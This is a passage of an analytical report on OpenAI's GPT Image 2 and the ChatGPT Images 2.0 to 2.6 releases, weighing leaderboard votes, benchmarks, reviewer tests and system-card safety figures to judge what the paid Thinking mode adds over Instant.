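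## What outside tests found, April to August 2026

Outside testers mostly measured GPT Image 2, the image model that both modes share. They usually reached it through the API, where a plain request uses no reasoning model or web search. Their results show much more about how well the model draws than about what Thinking adds. Several of the papers came out in the autumn but tested the April model.

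### Votes on Arena

Arena is a website where people see pictures from two anonymous models for the same prompt and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings, so that the gap between two models predicts how often one will beat the other. If a model is d points ahead, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

According to The Next Web, GPT Image 2 took first place within 12 hours of its release. Arena announced a text-to-image score of 1,512, which was 242 points ahead of Nano Banana 2, and called this its largest gap to date. With that lead, voters would be expected to prefer GPT Image 2 in about 80% of contests with Nano Banana 2, based on the rating formula 1 / (1 + 10^(−242/400)).

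GPT Image 2 had smaller leads in image editing and on a rival site, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which also uses blind votes. Around June, it scored 1,339 on that leaderboard, compared with 1,265 for GPT Image 1.5 and 1,255 for Nano Banana 2.

| Contest | Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arena, text to image, against Nano Banana 2 | 242 | 80% |
| Arena, editing one image, against second place | 125 | 67% |
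| Arena, editing several images, against second place | 90 | 63% |
| Artificial Analysis, against Nano Banana 2 | 84 | 62% |
| Artificial Analysis, against GPT Image 1.5 | 74 | 60% |

The two sites have different voters and prompts, so their ratings can differ. But the Artificial Analysis entry used the high quality setting and Arena's used medium, which makes the smaller lead more surprising. The gap may be partly because Arena's launch score was early. Arena's policy is to mark a score as preliminary if people tested the model anonymously before its release, and The Decoder had reported that GPT Image 2 was on leaderboards before the launch. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) recorded a revised score on 5 May that reflected "Arena's full user base", so the 1,512 is best read as a launch-day figure.

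The changelog also lists the entry as "gpt-image-2 (medium)", which is the model's API name and one of its quality settings. The entry has no label for thinking or search, whereas Nano Banana 2, which it beat, is marked "[web-search]". This suggests that people were voting on neither of ChatGPT's modes, but on something much closer to Instant than to Thinking.

Some commentators nevertheless credited the reasoning. A post on a Duke University (2026) blog site says GPT Image 2 has a 240-point lead because it pauses to plan the layout and correct itself. The Next Web wrote that most of the "quality premium" was in the reasoning features, behind the paywall. The Arena result doesn't support either claim. If anything, it suggests that free users received most of the improvement voters noticed.

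Votes are also a poor test of facts. Arena sorts its image prompts into seven overlapping categories, based on an analysis of more than four million prompts. Photorealistic and cinematic images make up about 43%. One category covers lettering, but none covers factual accuracy. A voter comparing two infographics about the Port Ellery Marathon could see which had the neater bars, but would have to look up the results to check the number of finishers. Few people are likely to do that for a picture they asked for out of curiosity.

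Arena also removes about 15% of prompts as noise, such as requests for a video or a text-only résumé. This filter, introduced in February 2026, raised the scores of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so the record gap in April may not be strictly comparable with gaps Arena reported earlier.

GPT Image 2 seems to have kept first place on Arena through the summer. On 10 August, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported that its model had passed those of Google, Meta and xAI, but did not list OpenAI among them.

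### Reasoning switched on and off

No academic test appears to have compared the quality of pictures made from the same prompts in Instant and Thinking. OpenAI could have made this comparison, but it graded the images from its safety test of both modes only for policy violations.

The nearest substitute is an experiment in *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of tasks at the limit of what image models can do. It used GPT Image 2.5, the September successor to GPT Image 2. Language models rewrote the prompts first. The image model and the grader stayed the same, so any change in the score should come from the rewriting or from chance.

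| Image model | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT Image 1 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| GPT Image 2 | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| GPT Image 2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| GPT Image 2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 |

The rewriting added 18.1 points to the strict score, nearly twice the 9.7 points that separate GPT Image 2.5 from GPT Image 1. On these tasks, having a good language model rewrite the prompt raised the score more than several generations of image model did. A longer prompt was not enough by itself, because PromptEnhancer-32B, a model specialised in rewriting prompts, brought almost no overall improvement.

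The gains were large in text fidelity and in what *GenOlympiad* calls latent computation (presumably working out something the prompt leaves unstated), but very limited in spatial and 3D reasoning. This makes sense if the language model can help only through words. It can solve an equation and put the answer in the prompt, but it can't easily describe how every face of a folded shape should look.

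This is the best evidence that Thinking mode's planning could be valuable, but it is indirect. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the models ChatGPT offered in April, and the tasks are far harder than making an ordinary poster. The experiment also didn't include web search or any step like checking the finished picture.

*Thinking in Pictures* also shows how imprecise such measurements can be. Nano Banana 2 gained 7.4 points from thinking in words before drawing, but even with 200 tasks, the confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 12.0.

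Most other benchmarks deliberately exclude what Thinking might add. *Can Image Models Imagine Time?* tested GPT Image 2 and seven other models on 750 prompts, each asking for four stages of a process in a two-by-two grid. It used the first image from a single request per prompt, with no follow-up or revision. This is a fair way to compare image models, but it would give a system no credit for catching its own mistakes and redrawing the image.

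### World knowledge and the value of search

GPT Image 2 did very well on the largest of the knowledge tests. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, studied 20,840 prompts from a working image platform to find out where image models fail for lack of knowledge. They then assembled 651 test prompts that call for outside knowledge, such as the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo or the flag of Bhutan with the correct dragon. Another 100 prompts needed none. An automated judge scored each picture from 0 to 100 on several components. These are some of the results for the 651 knowledge prompts:

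| Model | Checklist of key details | Match with reference pictures | Lettering | Image quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT Image 2 | 71.2 | 66.0 | 75.9 | 75.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 64.4 | 58.3 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Nano Banana | 41.0 | 33.2 | 28.0 | 57.1 |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 12.7 | 42.2 |

GPT Image 2 averaged only 0.1 points lower on the knowledge prompts than on the other 100, while Nano Banana Pro dropped 9.7 points and Qwen-Image-2 about 39. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to live search, which they say runs behind OpenAI's API.

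That explanation is doubtful, because GPT Image 2 can't start a search by itself. A developer could add search through a language model, but the researchers only infer from the score that a search took place, and they don't report a comparison of GPT Image 2 with search on and off.

There are at least two other explanations. GPT Image 2's training data runs to December 2025, so the model could have already learned what the Osaka mascot looks like. That data wouldn't include the current World Cup standings, another of their examples, but many of the subjects are much older, such as Bhutan's flag and the armour at Thermopylae.

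The other explanation is lettering, because a model that letters well has an advantage on the knowledge prompts whether or not it searches. Those prompts include timelines and labelled diagrams, which seem to require more drawing skill as well as more knowledge. Wang and colleagues treat lettering and image quality as separate from knowledge. In their table, Qwen-Image-2 scored 12.7 for lettering and 42.2 for image quality, which contradicts their statement that these scores held steady while the knowledge scores collapsed.

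A test with newer subjects gave a very different result. With the API's built-in web search enabled, GPT Image 2 scored 26.4 out of 100 on the July 2026 news prompts from Li and colleagues. Its scores ranged from 23.4 for entertainment to 29.9 for products. Nano Banana Pro scored almost the same overall, while Nano Banana 2 scored 34.9. All of the subjects appeared months after GPT Image 2's knowledge cutoff, so the model couldn't rely on its training.

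The two tests aren't on the same scale, but their results are hard to reconcile if search accounted for most of GPT Image 2's performance in the first. The simplest reading is that the model has a lot of built-in knowledge of the world up to the end of 2025, and that search was not a dependable substitute for that knowledge on difficult new subjects. Li and colleagues didn't run GPT Image 2 with search off either, so the 26.4 could include a large benefit from search or hardly any.

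Nano Banana 2 may have scored higher because it could use pictures from the web, while Nano Banana Pro could not. GPT Image 2's near tie with Pro would fit developers' suspicion that search in OpenAI's API returned only text. But the three models differ in many other ways, so the scores are only weak evidence for these explanations.

Search can also do damage. Wang and colleagues tried three policies with Qwen-Image-2. It drew from the prompt alone, or a language model searched for every gap it could identify, or a language model searched selectively:

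| What the prompt needs | No search | Search for every gap | Selective search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No outside knowledge | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Visual references | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Facts in text | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

Searching every time lowered scores by ten points on prompts that the model could already handle. Sometimes a misleading reference overrode correct knowledge, and sometimes the image model copied too much of a reference, including parts nobody had asked for. The figures for selective search somewhat overstate its benefit, because that policy also generated a picture without search results and kept the better of the two. Choosing between two pictures would help even if the search were useless.

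OpenAI has said that Thinking searches "as needed", which is the right policy on this evidence. Its success depends on how well the model recognises when to search, and none of these tests measured that for ChatGPT.

### Lettering and scientific diagrams

At launch, The Next Web reported a claim that OpenAI's model was about 99% accurate for text in any language, with the condition "if that figure holds in independent testing". *UltraText Bench* (2026) comes close to such a test for English and Chinese. GPT Image 2 had the highest composite score, 99.35 out of 100, and its scores stayed high at the hardest of three levels, where many other models' scores fell sharply.

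It did this on the low quality setting, and the set-up showed no sign of Thinking. This supports the view that the improvement in lettering comes from the image model and is available in Instant mode.

Despite the score of 99.35, about one in six of GPT Image 2's images lost marks on at least one of the six measures. The benchmark had 216 prompts in each language and asked for four images from each, and GPT Image 2 returned 1,723 images in total. Of these, 1,440 got full marks on every measure and 283 did not, so someone printing a restaurant menu would still want to read it first.

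The five missing images were safety refusals. *UltraText Bench* acknowledges that its automated judge can be wrong, and includes an image of computer code that got the top rating despite local disagreements. The result does not cover Japanese, Korean, Hindi or Bengali, which were part of the 99% claim.

*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) scored illustrations for the natural sciences from 0 to 1 on three main measures. GPT Image 2 came first for following instructions, with 0.664 to Nano Banana Pro's 0.629, and for "reasoning enrichment", with 0.334 to 0.281. It came fourth for semantic precision, with 0.703, behind Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro (0.747), Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0.

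Even the best model got only a third of the available credit for reasoning. Thinking should help most here, since a language model could work out the missing parts of a diagram before the image model draws it. The entry is labelled only "GPT Image 2", and no second entry runs a reasoning model first.

*Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) helps locate such failures by comparing GPT Image 2 and other image models with language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, that reason without drawing. If a language model can solve a problem in text but the image model gets it wrong in a picture, planning might fix the error. If both get it wrong, extra planning by the same language model probably won't help.

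### Reviewers' trials

Reviewers' tests are much smaller than the researchers', but they are closer to what a subscriber would see because reviewers more often used ChatGPT itself.

The Decoder is the only one of these reviewers to have published results from the same prompt in both modes. It asked for a horse riding an astronaut, a well-known difficult prompt because image models are trained on many more pictures of riders on horses than of horses on riders. Both modes got it right, but the Thinking picture looked more photographic. If that difference wasn't due to chance, Thinking improved only the style.

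ZDNET tested Images 2.0 on practical design work, and two second-hand summaries describe the results. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Images 2.0 Adds ‘Thinking’ to Generate Usable, Full-Page Graphics*, the tests showed big gains but also persistent errors that a person needed to review. SOURCE // NEWS's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Hands-On Test* adds that the reviewer began with a pre-release version, which at first had trouble drawing the ZDNET logo accurately.

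The facts in an infographic are harder to judge by eye. For Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026), published the day after the launch, Ina Fried made a poster for a fictional look-alike contest and an infographic against candy corn. The poster only has to look convincing, but an infographic about a real food can look convincing and still be wrong about its sugar content.

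Willison's task had a more definite answer. He asked several image models for a crowded scene with a raccoon holding a ham radio somewhere in it, then looked for the raccoon, sometimes with help from Anthropic's Claude. Nano Banana Pro's raccoon was far too easy to find because it was in the middle of the picture, larger than everyone else, with a white border around it. Willison called GPT Image 2 through the API with a short script, so this was another test of the image model without Thinking.

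None of these trials includes a case where Instant got a fact or a spelling wrong in a picture and Thinking got it right. Such cases surely exist, particularly for events after the cutoff. A few published pairs would help readers judge the value of a subscription better than more examples of attractive posters would.

### A fair comparison of the modes

GPT Image 2 led two independent voting sites and several benchmarks with different judges, and their agreement is strong evidence that it leads in general quality and lettering. The evidence for Thinking is weaker because it comes from experiments with other models and one pair of pictures. Reasoning plausibly helps with calculations and search with recent facts, but nobody has measured the size of either effect in ChatGPT.

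*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) made this kind of comparison for text, using instant and thinking settings across five models. These labels can be misleading. The "instant" condition for one Google model was really minimal thinking, because the model's lowest setting still allowed a little reasoning. In thinking mode, GPT-5.5 averaged fewer than 100 reasoning tokens per call, while a Qwen model used hundreds or thousands.

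For images, a tester would need at least four versions of each request:

| Version | Reasoning | Web search | Facts supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Instant | No | No | No |
| B. Instant with research done by hand | No | No | Yes |
| C. Thinking without search | Yes | No | No |
| D. Thinking | Yes | As the model decides | No |

Comparing A with C would measure the effect of reasoning, and comparing C with D would measure the effect of search. B is included because users can look up the facts and paste them in. If B does as well as D, Thinking mostly saves users from doing their own research.

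In the API, the tester can turn search off by leaving out the search tool. ChatGPT might also search less if told not to, but the tester would have to check whether it still searched. Ideally, the tester would run the main experiment in the API and repeat part of it in ChatGPT, because the two may work differently. The tester should keep the image size and quality setting the same throughout, and record how long the model reasoned and how often it searched.

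The prompts should include some that need no outside knowledge, some about well-known facts from before December 2025, and some about later events. Search would probably help most with the prompts about later events. The prompts that need no outside knowledge would show whether search does any harm, as it did with Qwen-Image-2.

People who don't know which version made a picture should rate its appearance and how well it follows the request. They should see the pictures in random order, without the model's notes or source links. Someone else should check the facts. *KnowVis* (2026) points out that an image can be appealing and still wrong, so a single rating would mix appeal with accuracy.

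Automated scores can be wrong in the same way. *FAGER* (2026) gives an example in which VQAScore, a common measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, rated incorrect drawings of an ethanol molecule above a correct one. FAGER has a language model list the facts that a prompt implies, refine the list with reference images, and turn it into questions about the picture. When comparing the modes, a person should also check that list against dated sources before seeing any results. For the marathon, one question would be whether the picture gives 11,250 finishers. The tester should report both the share of facts that were right and the share of pictures with no errors.

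Each prompt serves as its own control. If Tᵢ and Iᵢ are the scores of Thinking and Instant on prompt i, the average effect over n prompts is

Δ = (1/n) · Σ (Tᵢ − Iᵢ)

*Thinking in Pictures* gives a rough idea of how many prompts this would take. With 200 tasks, its interval for Nano Banana 2 extended 4.6 points either side of the estimate. Halving that interval would require about four times as many tasks, or 800. Its reported scores also imply that the baseline moved by more than a point between evaluation passes, so the graders should assess all the versions together.

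With 800 prompts, four versions of each prompt and four images per version, the test would need 12,800 images. At medium quality and the smallest square size in OpenAI's price list, they would cost about $680, plus the charges for reasoning and search. Checking the facts by hand would take much more time than generating the images and would probably cost more. All four versions of a prompt should run on the same day, because the web page with the answer might not have existed the day before.

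## Images 2.5 and 2.6, September to November 2026

OpenAI replaced Images 2.0 with ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026 and released Images 2.6 on 4 November. Both updates focused on speed and editing and reached every ChatGPT plan, including Free. In late October, OpenAI still listed thinking mode as a separate feature for subscribers, under the name "images with thinking".

### Images 2.5

In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI promised to cut the wait for an image by up to 50% compared with Images 2.0. It also promised that the model would change only what the user asked for and keep earlier changes through several rounds of editing without losing image quality. Some users of Images 2.0 had seen noise build up from one picture to the next.

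ChatGPT users also got Sketch, which turns a rough drawing into a finished picture, and templates for common formats such as posters. According to OpenAI's help page, when someone uses a template, ChatGPT may ask follow-up questions about details such as the visual style. The user then makes some of the decisions that a language model would otherwise make in Thinking mode.

OpenAI wrote that images containing real-world information had become more accurate. It gave no figure and didn't say whether the improvement came from newer training data, web search or something else.

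Developers got two models, GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. OpenAI recommended Flare for most applications and Sunburst for more precise edits when a longer wait is acceptable. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, Willison (2026) took Sunburst to be the stronger option. He gave it a line chart and asked for a raccoon scientist studying it. The result included the raccoon, but also a mug and three books with legible titles, none of which he had requested. Such additions might matter in a company's product photograph, though they hardly do in a joke picture.

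OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* calls Flare the small model and Sunburst the base model. It also cautions that a speed improvement on one workload doesn't guarantee the same improvement on another, so the 50% in the launch post may not apply to every workload.

GPT Image 2 had three quality levels, and the new models have five: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. A developer in the forum thread *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT* found that the five levels cover the same range of token costs as the old three, so "max" now costs what "high" used to. This could mislead anyone comparing prices, because someone who moves from GPT Image 2 and leaves the setting on "high" will pay less per image but will no longer be using the top setting.

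In TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out*, the reviewer found the new version quicker after a day of testing, but thought the Images feature was now overcrowded. The same reviewer had already preferred Images 2.0 to Google's Nano Banana 2, except for the wait.

### Images 2.6

OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced animated GIFs, more precise editing and image generation "50% faster than before". TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Images 2.6 update can bring your photos to life* counted only two new features for ChatGPT users: the GIFs and a persistent reference image, which a user uploads once and can then use for many edits. ChatGPT had begun saving a reference photo on 1 October, but only for virtual clothes try-ons, which OpenAI introduced that day.

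A GIF poses much the same problem as an image set, because its frames have to match. In OpenAI's example for developers, a monkey in a green coat raises a paper lantern, blinks and lowers the lantern. The animation has nine frames, each lasting 200 milliseconds. Thinking mode offered sets of up to eight images in April, but the frames of this GIF differ much less than the pages of a comic. OpenAI advises giving the subject a starting pose to return to and specifying whether the camera moves.

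Developers can also request an SVG file, which stores a picture as shapes instead of pixels, so a designer can recolour one part of a logo or enlarge it without blurring. With markup, another addition, the developer circles an object on a transparent layer and describes the change in words. In OpenAI's demonstration, both Flare and Sunburst changed a striped vase on a kitchen table to solid blue and kept the dried stems in it.

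Edits can still change parts of an image that were meant to stay the same. OpenAI tells developers who need part of an image to stay pixel-identical to paste the approved edit into the original themselves. On its help page from the Images 2.5 period, OpenAI also warns ChatGPT users that an edit may extend beyond the area they selected.

The two speed claims are hard to combine because "50% faster" could mean one and a half times the speed or half the time. Suppose an image took 60 seconds to draw in Images 2.0 and 30 in Images 2.5. In Images 2.6, it would take 20 seconds under the first reading and 15 under the second. The benefit is likely to be smaller in thinking mode. If reasoning and searching took another 60 seconds and didn't speed up, the whole request would go from 120 seconds in Images 2.0 to 75 at best in Images 2.6, a saving of less than 40%. These times are invented because OpenAI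 has not published separate ones for the two modes.

Between the two releases, weekly usage reported by OpenAI grew from more than 3 billion images in September to 4 billion in November, an increase of up to a third in eight weeks. Both totals combine ChatGPT with the API, with no separate figure for Thinking mode. OpenAI counted images rather than requests, so one set of eight would presumably add eight to the total.

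### Access to Thinking after Images 2.0

Just after the September launch, OpenAI's help page still listed images with thinking separately, for Plus, Pro and Business, the same plans as in April. The wording had not changed by late October, so everyone got Images 2.5, but free users still did not have Thinking.

Web search and image sets are less certain, because the help page doesn't define what "with thinking" includes.

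| Feature | Latest confirmation from OpenAI | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A separate thinking option for images | Help page, late October | Still separate |
| Plans with access | Help page, late October | Plus, Pro and Business |
| Web search | System card, April | Part of Thinking at launch |
| Several images from one prompt | System card, April | Part of Thinking at launch |

In April, OpenAI said that Thinking mode added live search and multiple images. It has kept the name and the list of plans, which suggests that both remain subscriber features. But the October page would look the same if OpenAI had, say, opened image sets to everyone.

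Images 2.6 came out about a week after that page. TechRadar reported that it was available at every subscription level, but this doesn't show who gets Thinking, because Images 2.0 and 2.5 were also available to everyone while Thinking was not.

Until 14 September, ChatGPT could automatically switch Plus and Pro users from Instant to a reasoning model when a question seemed to need it. OpenAI then ended this switching, except for safety purposes. A Plus subscriber who leaves the menu on Instant and asks for the Port Ellery infographic will therefore probably get a picture made in Instant, without this year's results.

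The menu changed on 7 October, when OpenAI introduced GPT-6, which offers reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High and a Pro option above them. OpenAI doesn't specify in its notes which levels count as "thinking" for images. The simplest reading is that anything above Instant does.

Access to a reasoning model still didn't guarantee access to images with thinking. The GPT-6 rollout included Enterprise customers, subject to their administrators' settings, but three weeks later, according to the help page, they were still waiting for the image feature, as they had been since April.

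There is also a little evidence of a visible difference between the modes in Images 2.5. The developer who worked out the prices noticed that ChatGPT first showed a nearly finished image, then replaced it with a retouched version. This didn't seem to happen with "instant". ChatGPT later began labelling the first image "preview". The preview could be a draft that the reasoning model had inspected and corrected, in which case users were seeing the checking step for the first time. It could equally be an early stage of ordinary rendering. The developer wanted to keep both versions because the retouching made improvements but lost some nuances.

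### The complexity setting

With Images 2.6, developers can adjust how much the image model plans before it draws. OpenAI's guide calls this setting `complexity`, and it can be low, medium or high. Flare and Sunburst both default to high, and there is no separate fee for the setting.

Quality is a separate setting that controls how much fine detail the model can render, such as the texture of cloth or small lettering. More complexity might help if the labels on a diagram point to the wrong parts, while a higher quality is worth trying if the labels are correctly placed but unreadable.

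OpenAI recommends high complexity for crowded layouts, dense text and prompts that leave design decisions open. For a small edit, such as changing the wording on a sign, it recommends starting with low, since more planning can lengthen the wait and introduce unwanted changes. If the prompt already specifies the layout, text and style, a higher level may make little visible difference.

OpenAI illustrates the levels with a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating in a packed stadium. Each version used the same prompt and medium quality:

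| Complexity | Trophy and shirts | The word "CHAMPIONS" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A crown on the trophy | On a large banner in front of the team |
| Medium | A laurel wreath on the cup, crests on the shirts | On a large banner in front of the team |
| High | Detailed folds in the blue paper shirts | On a sign in the stands |

The high version has the better composition, since the sign no longer draws attention away from the players. But OpenAI shows only one image per level, and the same prompt at the same level would also give different pictures each time. The example therefore shows what the setting is for, but not how much it helps. OpenAI advises developers to test more rigorously by changing one setting at a time, repeating each request, and comparing how often the results are good enough to use.

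Choosing a complexity level is like choosing between Instant and Thinking in that the user can wait longer for more planning, but the two choices differ in several ways.

| | Complexity in Images 2.6 | Instant or Thinking in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The developer, in the API | The ChatGPT user, from the model menu |
| What does the planning | The image model, according to OpenAI | Most likely a separate language model |
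| Web search | Not part of the setting as OpenAI describes it | In Thinking, as announced in April |
| Several images | A separate parameter, n, which repeats the prompt | A planned set in Thinking, as announced in April |
| Extra charge | None | A subscription |

The lack of search matters most in practice. High complexity could improve the layout of bars and captions in the Port Ellery infographic, but the developer would have to supply the figures of 12,500 starters and 11,250 finishers, or add a language model with search, as with GPT Image 2.

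OpenAI offers complexity control through the Image API, which developers call directly, without choosing a language model. In April, the evidence suggested that a language model outside the image model did the planning. By November, OpenAI was describing at least some planning as the image model's own work. Developers can't read the plan because GPT-Image-2.6 doesn't support `reasoning.summary`, the setting that returns a summary of a reasoning model's thinking.

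OpenAI hasn't disclosed which level ChatGPT uses. If it uses the same default as the API, even an Instant picture now involves a good deal of planning, and the modes now differ only in search, sets of images and checking.

OpenAI's control defaults to high, while the similar one in Google's Nano Banana 2 defaults to minimal. Comparing the two companies' models on default settings would therefore partly measure the difference in defaults.

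The setting makes it much easier to measure how much planning helps. A tester can run the same prompts at low and high complexity, with the same image model and quality and no search. OpenAI has not published results from such a test.

### The September system card

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* compares the two new models with Images 2.0 on prompts written to produce forbidden images. Each prompt resulted in a safe image, a block, or an unsafe image that the safeguards would have let through.

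| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Flare 2.5 | Sunburst 2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe picture | 75.2% | 79.4% | 77.0% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |

In April, the equivalent share for Images 2.0 was a little under 0.9% in both modes. Comparing the two cards does not establish that Images 2.0 became almost twice as dangerous over the summer, or that Sunburst was worse than the model it replaced.

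The prompts may explain much of the difference. In September, the rate for Images 2.0 ranged from 0.36% for hate to 2.56% for extremism, so a set with a different mix of topics would give a different total. OpenAI also counted blocked results differently. In April it generated the images first and then worked out which ones its checks would have caught, while in September it counted prompts that ended with no image shown. OpenAI may also have changed the safeguards or the automated grader between the two tests. It limits its findings to the test set and configurations it used.

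The September card has a single row for Images 2.0, with no mode specified, and no separate Thinking result for Images 2.5. It therefore doesn't show whether Thinking mode's April pattern of fewer violative images but lower recall continued.

A reader can compare the three models within the September card, because they all faced the same prompts. Even so, OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in unsafe pictures shown. It used an exact McNemar test, which ignores every prompt on which two models had the same outcome. If the old model alone failed on b prompts and the new model alone failed on c, then

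p = 2 · P(X ≤ min(b, c)), where X follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability ½

If b and c are equal, p is 1. If 20 prompts separated the models, a split of 13 to 7 in favour of the new one would give p = 0.26, a difference that could easily be luck. The split would have to be at least 15 to 5 for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Some of the differences by topic amount to only one or two pictures. The extremism rate fell from 2.56% to zero, but the percentages fit a set of 39 prompts, one of which got through in Images 2.0. In the category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the rate rose from 2.45% to 2.86% with Sunburst and 3.27% with Flare, which is consistent with six, seven and eight pictures out of 245.

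The evidence is firmer that the new models produced a safe picture more often in the first place. The increases over Images 2.0 were significant for both Sunburst and Flare, and blocks fell by a similar amount.

### Reasoning written inside an image

The September card also says that OpenAI gave the image models existing tests of language models' knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Each model had to draw a picture containing a scratchpad, where it worked through the problem, and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the answer, using the original marking criteria.

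The scratchpad gives an image model something like the intermediate steps of a reasoning model. If the model draws these steps before the answer, or at the same time, they could influence the result. The scratchpad is a reasonable way to test the image model's knowledge without help from a language model.

Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached OpenAI's High threshold in biology or in cybersecurity, which OpenAI had left out of its April test. OpenAI still kept the stricter biology safeguards it had introduced for Images 2.0.

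The method could underestimate the models, since a picture has limited room for intermediate steps and a smudged digit can spoil a correct answer. More importantly, it doesn't measure what Thinking mode can do, in which a much more capable language model can solve the problem, search for missing facts and give the image model finished text to draw. A low score for the image model alone therefore offers little reassurance about the two models combined.

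### The November system card

OpenAI published another system card for Images 2.6. *Deployment safety*, the company's index of system cards, describes it as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. The description doesn't indicate whether the card separates Instant from Thinking.

GIFs are a new kind of output for OpenAI's safeguards to check. They are plausibly harder to check than still images, because harmful content may appear in only a few frames or only in the movement between them.
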